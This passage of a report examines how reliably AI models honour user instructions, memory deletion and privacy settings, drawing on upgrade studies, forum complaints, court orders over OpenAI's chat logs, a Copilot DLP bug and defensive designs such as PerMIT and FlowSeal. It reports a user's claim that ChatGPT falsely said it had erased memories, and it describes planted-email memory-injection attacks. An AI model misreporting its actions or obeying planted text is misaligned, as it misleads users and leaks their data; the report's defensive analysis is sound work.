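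Some of the smaller regression rates, including part of the 2.3% for the latest Gemini Flash update, may come from variation between runs. Three identical runs of the Gemini models gave almost the same average accuracy, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions. More importantly, grading search results is a different task from following a user's wishes. The study shows what can happen to a fixed instruction when the model changes, but its rates don't carry over to custom instructions.

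### Moving learned preferences to a new model

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies personal adapters on phones. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on one user's history, that adjusts the general model supplied with the phone. The researchers used the film tags of 19 people from LaMP, a public benchmark. Each personal model had to predict which of 15 tags its user would give a film.

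An adapter fits the internal structure of one model. When a phone moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the new model had fewer layers, most of a different type, and a vocabulary of 248,000 word fragments instead of 152,000, so the old adapter could not load. The phone could fall back on the manufacturer's general film-tagging adapter, but that contains nothing about the user.

Heirloom, the researchers' system, uses the old personal model to teach the new one before the phone deletes it. The old model rereads film descriptions that the user once tagged, without the tags, and records how likely it thinks each tag is. The phone then unloads the old model and trains a new adapter to reproduce these probabilities. For a film $x$, the training reduces the difference

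$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_{\ell} p_T(\ell \mid x) \log \frac{p_T(\ell \mid x)}{p_S(\ell \mid x)}$$

where $p_T$ is the old model's probability for tag $\ell$ and $p_S$ the new model's. The difference is zero when the two agree exactly.

| Upgrade | Old personal model | New model, general adapter | New model, Heirloom | Change with Heirloom | Correct answers lost with Heirloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
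| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | +1.9 points | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | +0.6 points | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | −0.3 points | 13% |

Without the user's adapter, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. Heirloom recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy, and the small remaining changes are too uncertain to count as gains or losses. The personal information clearly came from the old model, because accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the original when a version without the user's adapter was used as the teacher.

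The last column shows that individual answers changed here too, even though the average did not. About one in seven of the answers that the old personal model got right were wrong after the move, but others became right and offset these. In a second task, predicting the star ratings that 100 people gave products, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.9 points when Heirloom could use 128 past reviews, but it fell for 67 of the 100 users.

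Chen and colleagues also tested an update that kept the model's structure, so the old adapter still loaded. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, results got worse for 18 of the 19 users, and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong. This failure could be harder to notice because there would be no loading error.

On a OnePlus 15 phone, one transfer took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery, so a phone could do it overnight. The accuracy figures come from small models tested on benchmark histories, and the users were not testing a commercial assistant.

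Heirloom does not need the tags that the user chose, so a phone can delete them without losing the personalisation. This avoids storing private records, but the adapter has learned from those tags, as the researchers acknowledge, and the new adapter learns from the old one. If a user deleted a tag to end its influence, that influence could still pass from model to model, with no record left to delete. The experiments did not test this.

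In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tackled the same problem for soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of numbers, trained for one user, that goes into the model's input in place of words. It works only with the model it was trained for. Retraining every user's prompt after each upgrade takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single network, PUMA, to convert old prompts into ones the new model can use.

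The researchers tested PUMA on predicting star ratings from Amazon and Yelp reviews and clicks on news stories. For Amazon's film and television reviews, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.944 stars with the old model. It rose to 1.235 when the new model received random numbers in place of the user's prompt. Retraining every prompt reduced the error to 0.941, and PUMA reduced it to 0.914. When trained on only 2,000 of the 30,287 users, PUMA reached 0.932 in about half an hour, compared with 24 hours for full retraining. Moving prompts through five models in succession did not make the predictions noticeably worse.

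Surprisingly, translated prompts beat freshly trained ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shared translator finds more general patterns than separate training for each user. Another possible explanation is that the translator, which has 88 million adjustable values and learns from real ratings, makes the new model better at predicting anyone's ratings. Training the same network on random prompts would have separated the two explanations, but their comparison used random prompts without the network. The error figures are also averages, so they don't show how many users got worse predictions.

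The translator learns from the selected users' records to serve everyone else, so a company would have to decide whether it could select people who had refused to let their data be used for training. A user also can't open a soft prompt and delete the part about sesame, as she could with a saved memory.

### Complaints about ignored instructions

Some ChatGPT users report that new models ignore their written instructions. Custom GPTs and projects let users set up ChatGPT for a particular purpose with its own instructions. In *GPT-5.5 ignores Custom GPT and Project instructions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that the model departs from these instructions in its first reply in every new chat. The user had checked that the instructions did not contradict one another.

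Another user, ginasandra, reports a less regular problem in *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?* With the same settings, GPT-5.5 would adopt the requested chatty tone one day and drop it in a new chat the next. The reply in the thread promised to pass on the feedback but did not explain the inconsistency.

The most detailed complaint, *GPT-5.2 deprioritizes user context (custom instructions & memory)*, compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 over long conversations. The user who wrote it has complex post-traumatic stress disorder, which their saved profile mentioned. With "Reference chat history" on, GPT-5.1 kept taking the diagnosis into account, while GPT-5.2 increasingly ignored it and gave general safety responses. With the setting off, GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem when the user pointed it out. The user concludes that GPT-5.2 cannot process so much accumulated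 information and drops personal details first.

That conclusion is a guess. The post gives no results for GPT-5.1 with the setting off, so readers cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the history. An assistant's admission, when confronted, that it behaved badly is also weak evidence that it behaved differently. None of the three writers counted successes and failures, and people who are satisfied with an update seldom post about it.

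The complaints are still useful because they suggest different faults. If instructions fail from the first reply in every chat, the software may not be adding them to the context, or the model may be disregarding them. Failures that come and go could result from normal variation, routing or an unannounced update. Failures that depend on chat history would suggest that old conversations are weakening the effect of the instructions. Users can't tell these causes apart because they see neither the context nor the exact model version that answered.

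### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same users' settings on successive versions of a commercial assistant. The closest comparison is the benchmark by Li and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor and seven of the eight OpenAI models scored below chance. Like the other controlled tests, this benchmark did not use any product's settings.

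Old chat logs are not enough to show whether an update changed how well a model follows instructions, because users also adapt to the new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyses logs from WildChat, a service that offered GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and reports signs that people may start experimenting again with the wording of their requests after a switch. If an instruction seemed to work less well after an update, the new wording could explain some of the difference.

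A controlled study would set up several accounts with identical instructions and memories, then send the same requests many times to the old and new models while both were available. It would also need accounts without the instructions, to show how each model behaves by default. Where developers can still use a retired model, a simpler study could send the same text to it and the new model, but this would leave out ChatGPT's own instructions and memory software.

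Leila could run a small comparison herself by asking each model for lunch ideas in 20 new chats while both are available. If the new model suggested tahini six times and the old one never did, she would have good reason to distrust the new one. But even if the new model gave 20 sesame-free answers, its failure rate could still be about one in seven.

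## User reports, incidents and legal orders

Few users repeat a request in 20 new chats to see how often it fails. Most post about one failure they noticed, though a single post may show what kind of failure it was. Company notices and court records are better evidence about individual cases, because someone had to admit or prove the facts.

### Deleted memories that came back

d_el_ez (2025), in *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes asking ChatGPT to clear its memories. The screen showed ChatGPT using its memory tool, and ChatGPT then replied that the memories were gone. When the user asked for a list, it gave none. After more questions, it offered 11 examples of things it might remember about a person, and seven matched memories it had saved. The settings page still showed the memories, and in a new chat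 ChatGPT reported having them.

The user concluded that ChatGPT had lied to keep information it considered valuable. Commenters suggested instead that the model may have used the tool incorrectly and reported success because it had tried. They also suggested that it may have been continuing the conversation in the most likely way, since an assistant that has just said its memory is empty would be expected to remember nothing. One commenter had worked at You.com, an AI search company, where users could not clear the memory by asking the assistant and had to use the settings page.

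The seven matches are the least surprising part, because Rehberger found in 2025 that ChatGPT's saved memories were in its system instructions. They were therefore probably in the context before the user asked for anything, and deleting them from the store would not have removed them from a chat already under way. Some of the 11 examples may also have fitted many people. Asking the same question from a new account would show how many were lucky guesses.

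Neither explanation accounts for the settings page. The account's records might, because the chat records that Dash and colleagues analysed included the model's messages to the memory tool and the tool's replies. If the records held no deletion request, the model had reported a deletion it never requested. If the tool had confirmed the deletion, either the store was at fault or the page was slow to update, and checking the page again the next day would show which.

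The user tried again with saved memories on and chat history off. ChatGPT again said it had no memories, but it mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which was close to the truth. After the user switched memory off and on again, ChatGPT still said it had no memories, and this time its answers were consistent with that, even in new chats. The user suspected a delay and admitted that the evidence was noisy. The job could also have come from a saved memory, since saved memories were still on.

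In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, another user reports deleting a detailed profile from the settings page and telling ChatGPT to erase everything. The profile covered family, places, creative work and physical appearance. New chats still had the information, and ChatGPT printed the whole list again when asked to audit its memory. The user blames a server-side cache that restores deleted data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether such a cache exists.

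Guessing cannot explain correct details about a whole family. A delay is possible, because the user does not say how long they waited. The most likely explanation is that the details were also stored elsewhere, since the user describes deleting the profile but not the chats, files or connected apps that might contain them. The audits could have made matters worse, because each one put the full list into a new chat.

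To find out, the user would have to delete every source, including the audit chats, wait more than 30 days and then give ChatGPT a task that needed one of the details. Switching off chat history would be a quicker first test, because any details that then disappeared would probably have come from old chats. It would be far more serious if the details appeared in an unpersonalised temporary chat, because no memory should enter the context there.

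The time a deleted fact takes to reappear also helps identify the cause. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) opens with an assistant mentioning a detail months after a user deleted the chat containing it. Rojas names no such user and seems to intend the scene as an illustration. If it did happen, slow deletion would be an unlikely cause after so many months, and the first thing to check would be whether the assistant had saved a memory from the chat.

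### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. Other publishers joined, and they wanted ChatGPT's past replies as evidence that it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those replies.

Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep all its output log data, and asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She still had no clear answer by May. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

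OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the preservation order, arguing that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it was already keeping. Wang replied with a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete more than others do, the surviving chats are not a fair sample. OpenAI objected again in its filing *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

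By this logic, deleting a chat was part of the reason to keep it. If Leila had deleted the March chat because she disliked having her allergy on file, OpenAI would still have had to store it, along with chats that other people had deleted to hide what they had done.

The order covered temporary chats as well as deleted ones, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The table combines the court's documents with OpenAI's own account, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

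| Chats | While the order applied | After 26 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted and temporary chats on Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts | OpenAI kept them | Stored chats stay; new ones follow the usual deletion schedule |
| The same chats, if sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | OpenAI kept them | OpenAI no longer has to keep them |
| Developers' requests without a zero-retention agreement | OpenAI kept them | Stored data stays; new data follows the usual schedule |
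| Developers' requests under a zero-retention agreement | OpenAI never stored them | No change |
| Enterprise and Edu accounts | Exempt | No change |
| Accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites | OpenAI kept them | OpenAI still keeps old and new data, wherever users are |

Those end dates come from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved on 9 October. The European exception depends on where a request came from, so chats a French user sent while on holiday in Florida would stay in storage.

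In October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September of that year. The data starts before the 13 May order, probably because chats deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day deletion period on that date. According to OpenAI, the data is in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open, and the company can use it only to meet legal obligations. It also said it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time". Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* reported that the stored chats would remain accessible to the publishers. The agreement covers only preservation, so it doesn't settle which account is right.

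If OpenAI did keep the stored data separate, the order cannot explain the user reports, even though d_el_ez posted five days after Wang issued it. The order affected whether OpenAI still held a deleted chat, but a copy kept only for legal purposes would not reach ChatGPT's context, so the order should have had no effect on whether ChatGPT used or mentioned the chat. OpenAI also stated that users' training choices continued to apply.

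### Who a setting binds

OpenAI promises to erase a chat when Leila deletes it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. That promise does not bind the publishers or the court. A setting controls what the provider chooses to do with data, and a judge who needs the data as evidence can override it.

Ars Technica reported that the court also turned away the few ChatGPT users who tried to intervene, because they were not parties to the lawsuit. Only OpenAI could argue for their privacy, and it had its own reasons for not wanting the publishers to search its logs. Wang tried to reassure users, telling a hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

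Chats that users had never deleted were more exposed. In January 2026 Stein confirmed that OpenAI must give the publishers 20 million chat logs from the tens of billions it had kept. He called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought they were sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles.

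Unlike the forum users, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting too much. They allege that the company destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). They also asked the court to find out whether OpenAI can restore deleted chats. If it can, deletion is less final than users believe. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (ABC News, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI opposed the request in August and denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

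Data that a company never stores is safest from this kind of order. The 2025 order did not affect developers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Consumers had no equivalent option, since OpenAI keeps a copy of even temporary chats for up to 30 days.

### Copilot and the confidential folders

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails and files as confidential and write data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which are rules that stop software from processing labelled items. One such policy, meant to keep labelled items out of Copilot Chat, failed in early 2026.

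*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails while confidentiality labels and DLP policies were in place. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026). In its advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft deployed a fix. It adds that sent messages presumably included whole threads, so confidential emails from other people could also have reached Copilot.

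This control was enforced by the system, but it failed in two folders until it was repaired. An administrator who tested the policy with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work. Finding the fault required putting a labelled email in every folder and asking Copilot about each one, which is easy to do if the administrator thinks to include folders such as Drafts.

### Google and the tracking switch

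A Google case unrelated to assistants is the clearest example of a company paying for what happened after users switched a setting off. The setting, supplemental Web & App Activity, controls whether Google saves a user's activity on sites, apps and devices that use its services. Users who had turned it off sued because Google still collected anonymised data about what they did in other companies' apps.

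In September 2025 a San Francisco jury awarded $425,651,947 to a class of 98 million users. It found Google liable for invasion of privacy and intrusion upon seclusion, though not under California's computer-access law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* put the payout at about $4 per class member. Google argued that users had consented, because its policies allowed for anonymised collection, but the jury disagreed. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* quotes the foreperson as saying that the consent language "should be a little more obvious".

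The users then asked for more, including $2.36 billion of Google's profits, deletion of the data, destruction of any models built with it and an outside monitor. District Judge Richard Seeborg refused all of this in January 2026. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026), he held that collecting the data was not illegal in itself and that Google's wrong was misdescribing what the switch did. He thought Google had since cured the core problem by adding a notice that, whatever the settings, it can collect "data that is not associated with your account". He also reasoned that the damages had already compensated users for the data Google held, including the money Google might still make from it.

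The users won about $4 each and a clearer notice, but the switch still does not stop the collection, and Google still has the old data.

The ruling matters for assistants because their settings have similar gaps. Google's Gemini controls, for instance, do not cover its use of anonymised chats to improve its services. Under Seeborg's reasoning, a court would ask whether Google had told users this plainly, and a company could comply by rewriting a help page. But the ruling is by one judge applying California law, and Google has denied wrongdoing and plans to appeal, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). In August Seeborg also denied Google's motion for judgment in its favour and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026).

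### Erasure and opt-out in law

Statutes give users some rights that don't depend on the controls a company provides. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company must respond within a month, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. A saved memory or a line in a summary counts as personal data, just as the original message does. If Leila lived in Lyon, she could ask OpenAI to erase what it holds about her allergy without naming each place it is stored, and it would be up to OpenAI to find the copies.

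Article 17 has exceptions, including for legal claims and for duties under EU or member state law. A New York court order does not create such a duty, which may be why the parties dropped European chats from the 2025 agreement. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, attribute the exclusion to privacy compliance. For the four months before the agreement, OpenAI had kept European chats too. On whether this broke the GDPR, it said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

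Article 21 gives people a right to object when a company justifies its use of their data by its own legitimate interests or by a public task. If someone objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. Whether Leila could object to an assistant's memory, or to training on her chats, therefore depends on the justification the company has chosen. Health data, such as an allergy, needs a further justification, often explicit consent.

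The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives consumers a right to deletion, but only for personal information that a business has collected from them. That clearly covers what Leila typed, but less clearly what the assistant inferred, such as a note that she worries about eating out. A business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45, and the exceptions include data it is legally required to keep. Since 2025 the Act has specified that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it, so a company can't argue that the format alone puts the data outside the law.

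The Act's opt-outs are narrower than the GDPR's right to object. Consumers can stop a business from selling their information or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services, and they can limit some uses of sensitive information. They have no general right to object to a business's own uses of their data, so a Californian who wants her chats kept out of training usually depends on the setting the company offers.

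None of the court cases above enforced these rights against an assistant's memory. The $425.7 million awarded against Google is compensation under California's constitution and common law, not a regulator's fine. In the New York case, the court has treated ChatGPT's deleted chats only as evidence, and the party seeking a penalty wanted OpenAI to delete less.

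## Engineering that would make the controls dependable

A control is dependable if it fails rarely enough for how someone uses it, and if somebody has good evidence of that. Both conditions are matters of arithmetic, which shows why better prompts and more testing are not enough on their own.

### The reliability arithmetic

Suppose a model honours a preference in each reply with probability $p$, and the replies are independent of one another. The chance that $n$ replies all honour it is

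$$p^n$$

If each reply has a 99% chance of leaving out sesame, Leila has a 37% chance of getting through 100 replies without a mention of it. At 99.9% per reply, she has a 90% chance. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 replies, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

Testers face a similar sum. If the true leak rate is $r$, then $n$ independent probes all come back clean with probability $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, which is roughly

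$$r_{95} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company that claims a leak rate under 0.1% needs about 3,000 probes without a leak to support that claim, and one that claims a rate under 0.001% needs about 300,000.

Real errors tend to cluster, which changes both calculations. Suppose a bug keeps the preference out of the context for one user in 100, and everyone else's preference always works. The average success rate is still 99%, but 99 users get a perfect run and one gets 100 failures. More generally, if the success rate $P$ varies between users, the share of users with a perfect run is the average of $P^n$, which is never lower than the average $P$ raised to the power $n$. The simple formula therefore underestimates most users' chance of a perfect run and does not show that a few users have all the failures.

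For testers, clustering makes probes worth less. Suppose the 3,000 probes are 100 questions asked 30 times each. If the results for one question have a correlation of $\rho$, the probes are worth about

$$\frac{3000}{1 + (30-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$ that is 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Accounts matter even more. If deletion fails for a whole account, thousands of questions to that account amount to one probe of whether deletion works.

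No company could run 300,000 probes on every setting after every update. To support strict claims, a company needs controls whose correctness follows from how the software works. It can then use tests to look for bugs.

### Permission checks before retrieval

The most direct measure is to check permission before the software searches memory, so that forbidden data never reach the model. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a formal rule for this. Leaving out the label for the policy in force, the software may read an item $d$ for user $u$ and agent $g$ in context $c$ only if

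$$\kappa(d) \le C \;\wedge\; u \in \mathrm{ACL}(d) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{scope}(d) \cap \Theta(g) \neq \varnothing \;\wedge\; \mathrm{purpose}(c) \in \mathrm{Purpose}$$

The item's sensitivity class $\kappa(d)$ must not exceed the permitted maximum $C$. The user must be on the item's access list, the item's scope must overlap with the agent's allowed scope $\Theta(g)$, and the purpose must be allowed. If Leila's allergy is health data and she is writing to her bank, the item fails the test and stays in the database.

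*SAFE-Mem* (2026) filters memory entries before ranking them, so it selects what goes into the context only from permitted entries. It also limits how the assistant may use each entry. For example, the assistant can report a claim from a web page but can't adopt it as the user's own preference. A model decides what kind of use each request calls for by reading only the request, so a planted memory cannot influence that decision.

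*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, reports a test in which the database itself enforced access rules on each row. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. By the rule above, 1,000 clean queries are compatible with a leak rate of 0.3%, so this result alone doesn't show an improvement. The design gives more reason for confidence, because the database applies the same rule to every query, however the user words it.

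A system can also pass a privacy test because its search is poor. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory systems would withhold protected facts from unauthorised people when given no explicit access rule. The systems kept secrets mostly because they failed to find them. With one keyword search method, the conversation containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the 73 questions. A company that improved its search would weaken this accidental protection, even if it changed no privacy settings.

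Summaries need the same access checks as the records they came from. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends checking access whenever an agent retrieves or reuses a memory, so that a shared summary doesn't expose information restricted in its sources. This requires a log of each summary's sources, such as the provenance graph in Ohrimenko's DeLLM.

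### Confirmation before storage

Permission checks rely on memory entries being correct and correctly labelled. The assistant can make both more likely by showing the user each proposed memory, with its source, before saving it.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined ChatGPT records donated by 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. A language model labelled 21.31% of the 179,057 conversations as containing personal health data. More than 95% of the saved memories followed a message in which the user hadn't asked ChatGPT to save anything, close to the share Dash and colleagues found. They also report that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. For example, someone who asked about a bad week of sleep might end up with a note about insomnia. Asking users to confirm each memory would give them a chance to reject such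 notes.

Recording where text came from would help with pasted text. When Leila pastes her mother's email, the software can detect that the word "remember" was pasted. It could treat the sentence as material to read rather than as a command, and ask Leila before saving any of it.

Asking users to approve each saved memory would interrupt them. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the 65 people with saved memories had about 32 each, so they would have seen about that many prompts over the whole period. That seems tolerable, though people who see the same prompt repeatedly may start approving without reading. ChatGPT's newer running summary would be harder to confirm because it has no separate items and changes in the background.

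Asking users only about sensitive matters would interrupt them less. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes a design in which users first choose which sensitive categories to protect, and the system keeps such information out of lasting memory unless there is a clear reason to store it. *MemPrivacy* (2026) sets rules by level of sensitivity. One rule lets the system use emotional remarks only to adjust its tone in the current conversation, not to build a health profile.

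### PerMIT and its machine-checked theorems

Confirmation protects memory only if hostile text can't influence the assistant in some other way. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system designed around that requirement and proves its guarantees.

PerMIT treats only what the user has typed or confirmed as trusted. Everything else, including web pages, emails, pasted text and all tool output, enters memory as untrusted. The system uses a protected model, which plans and chooses tools but can't read untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which can read that text but has no tools. The protected model has seven memory operations: write a note, recall an entry, search untrusted memory, have the quarantined model write a summary, display something to the user, request confirmation, and delete an entry.

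Suppose Leila's agent receives an email saying that her doctor has ruled out the allergy. PerMIT stores the text as untrusted. When she later asks for a lunch recipe, the protected model can read her own typed statement about sesame, but a search of untrusted memory returns only a handle, an identifier that reveals nothing about the content. If the protected model requests the text, the software shows Leila the exact words and their source and asks for her approval. If she refuses, the software reports only her refusal to the model. If she accepts, the software makes a trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted.

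Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. One, Action Integrity, guarantees that for every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, the user either typed it or approved it in exactly that form for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, in which the user types the same things and all random choices match, while the untrusted content may differ in any way. Let $\mathrm{DT}$ be the complete record of what the software displayed and what the user decided, and $\mathrm{Beh}_P$ the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

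$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_2)$$

A hostile email can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on the user's screen. This prevents the concealment that memory injection depends on. Leila could still approve a false statement, because PerMIT bases trust on where a value came from and who approved it, not on whether it is true.

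The main single-user proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The result holds for sessions of any length and for any behaviour by the protected model. Some parts are proved only on paper, including the full handling of batches and everything about sharing memories between users. Lean can't confirm that a real product follows the mathematical model, and the theorems don't cover information that leaks through timing.

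PerMIT was tested on the Trojan Hippo attacks, in which a planted email later makes an agent send private information to the attacker. Up to 80% of attacks succeeded against undefended memory on the four main models. With a language model deciding what to approve, none succeeded on any of seven models. When the approval step let everything through, 10% succeeded on two of the four main models and none on the other two, so the quarantine probably provided most of the protection. The comparison systems faced 20 attacks per configuration. If PerMIT did too, the true success rate in a configuration where no attacks succeeded could still be as high as about 14%. Nobody has yet tried attacks that adapt to the approving model.

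The main drawback is mistaken refusals. The four main models rejected between 9% and 14% of harmless requests when they acted as their own approvers, and two small separate models rejected between 8% and 32%. The researchers did not measure how much time people would spend on approvals.

PerMIT can also share approved entries among many users. In simulations, the risk of accepting a poisoned entry rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, so the researchers recommend reviewers from different models and users.

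### Information-flow control

PerMIT stops outsiders from changing what the assistant does, but it does little to keep Leila's own data private. She typed the sentence about her allergy, so the agent can email those exact words to any address she has typed or approved for email, without asking her first. Once she approves a value for a tool, the approval has no limit on purpose or time.

Information-flow control aims to prevent unwanted disclosure. The software labels data, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before data leave the system. Shim, Karim and colleagues built FlowSeal, a system of this kind, for agents that answer messages from other people (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). In one test case, a man's former wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from an agent that holds it.

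FlowSeal takes its labels from ownership records, such as an email's sender or a document's access list, so no model has to guess what is sensitive. A text made from several sources gets the highest label among them:

$$\ell(o') = \max_i \ell(o_i)$$

Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing tool call. It lets content $c$ go to destination $d$ only if $\ell(c) \le \ell(d)$, or if a separate model, which sees only the protected records and the proposed message, judges the message safe. Nothing the outsider writes can make the code skip this check. The proof of confidentiality holds unless the separate model makes a mistake.

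In one attack, an outsider disguised a request for private facts as shared work on a document. The table shows how much leaked and how many harmless tasks the agent completed when parts of FlowSeal were switched off in turn.

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed privacy instructions only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FlowSeal without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
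| Interceptor with a checker that blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |
| Interceptor with a checker that allows everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Code ensures that the check runs, but the quality of the check depends almost entirely on the model that does it. The version that blocks everything completed no tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was a stranger and nobody answered requests for permission.

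Across all the attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it leaked nothing, while a defence that only advised the model leaked 34.7%. FlowSeal added about $0.017 and 37% more time to each run. The study left out prompt injection, so an agent would need other protection against hostile instructions in email. FlowSeal was also too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent to disclosure, it delivered the information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences.

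*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes software that decides separately whether to send each value in a tool call. If an agent booking a hotel fills in the dates, a phone number and a home address, the software can send the dates, ask before sending the phone number and remove the address. It checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it, then applies a fixed rule.

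On 120 invented travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, ArguShield cut unauthorised silent disclosure from 0.84 to 0.09 on ordinary tasks and from 0.76 to 0.06 on high-risk ones. Agents given only a privacy instruction leaked even less, about 0.04, but completed only about 72% of tasks, compared with 97% under ArguShield. The 97% figure assumes the user approves every request. ArguShield also judged what each task needed from the test's written success criteria, which a live assistant would not have.

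### Checks on the finished reply

Software can check a reply against a preference that is specific enough to test. It can count words for "keep replies under 100 words" and look for list markers for "no bullet points". For "never suggest sesame", it can search the reply for sesame, tahini, hummus and halva, and have the model generate another answer if any of them appear.

This check works the same way after the company changes the model. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of replies and the check catches 95% of the mistakes, one reply in 2,000 still fails. The chance of 100 replies without a mistake rises from 37% to 95%. The actual gain would be smaller if the model tends to make mistakes on unusual dishes, because a word list is also likely to miss those.

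The check needs the complete reply, so the assistant can't display words as it writes them. It may also reject useful sentences, such as "this dressing contains no tahini". It doesn't help with a preference like "be less formal", which has no exact form.

### Testing users' settings before each release

Before a release, a company can run the same requests through the old and new versions of its system, using a fixed set of accounts with typical settings. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends keeping such a collection, known as a golden set, under version control, with 50 to 200 cases so that developers can run it after every change. Commey also recommends recording the exact prompts and model versions.

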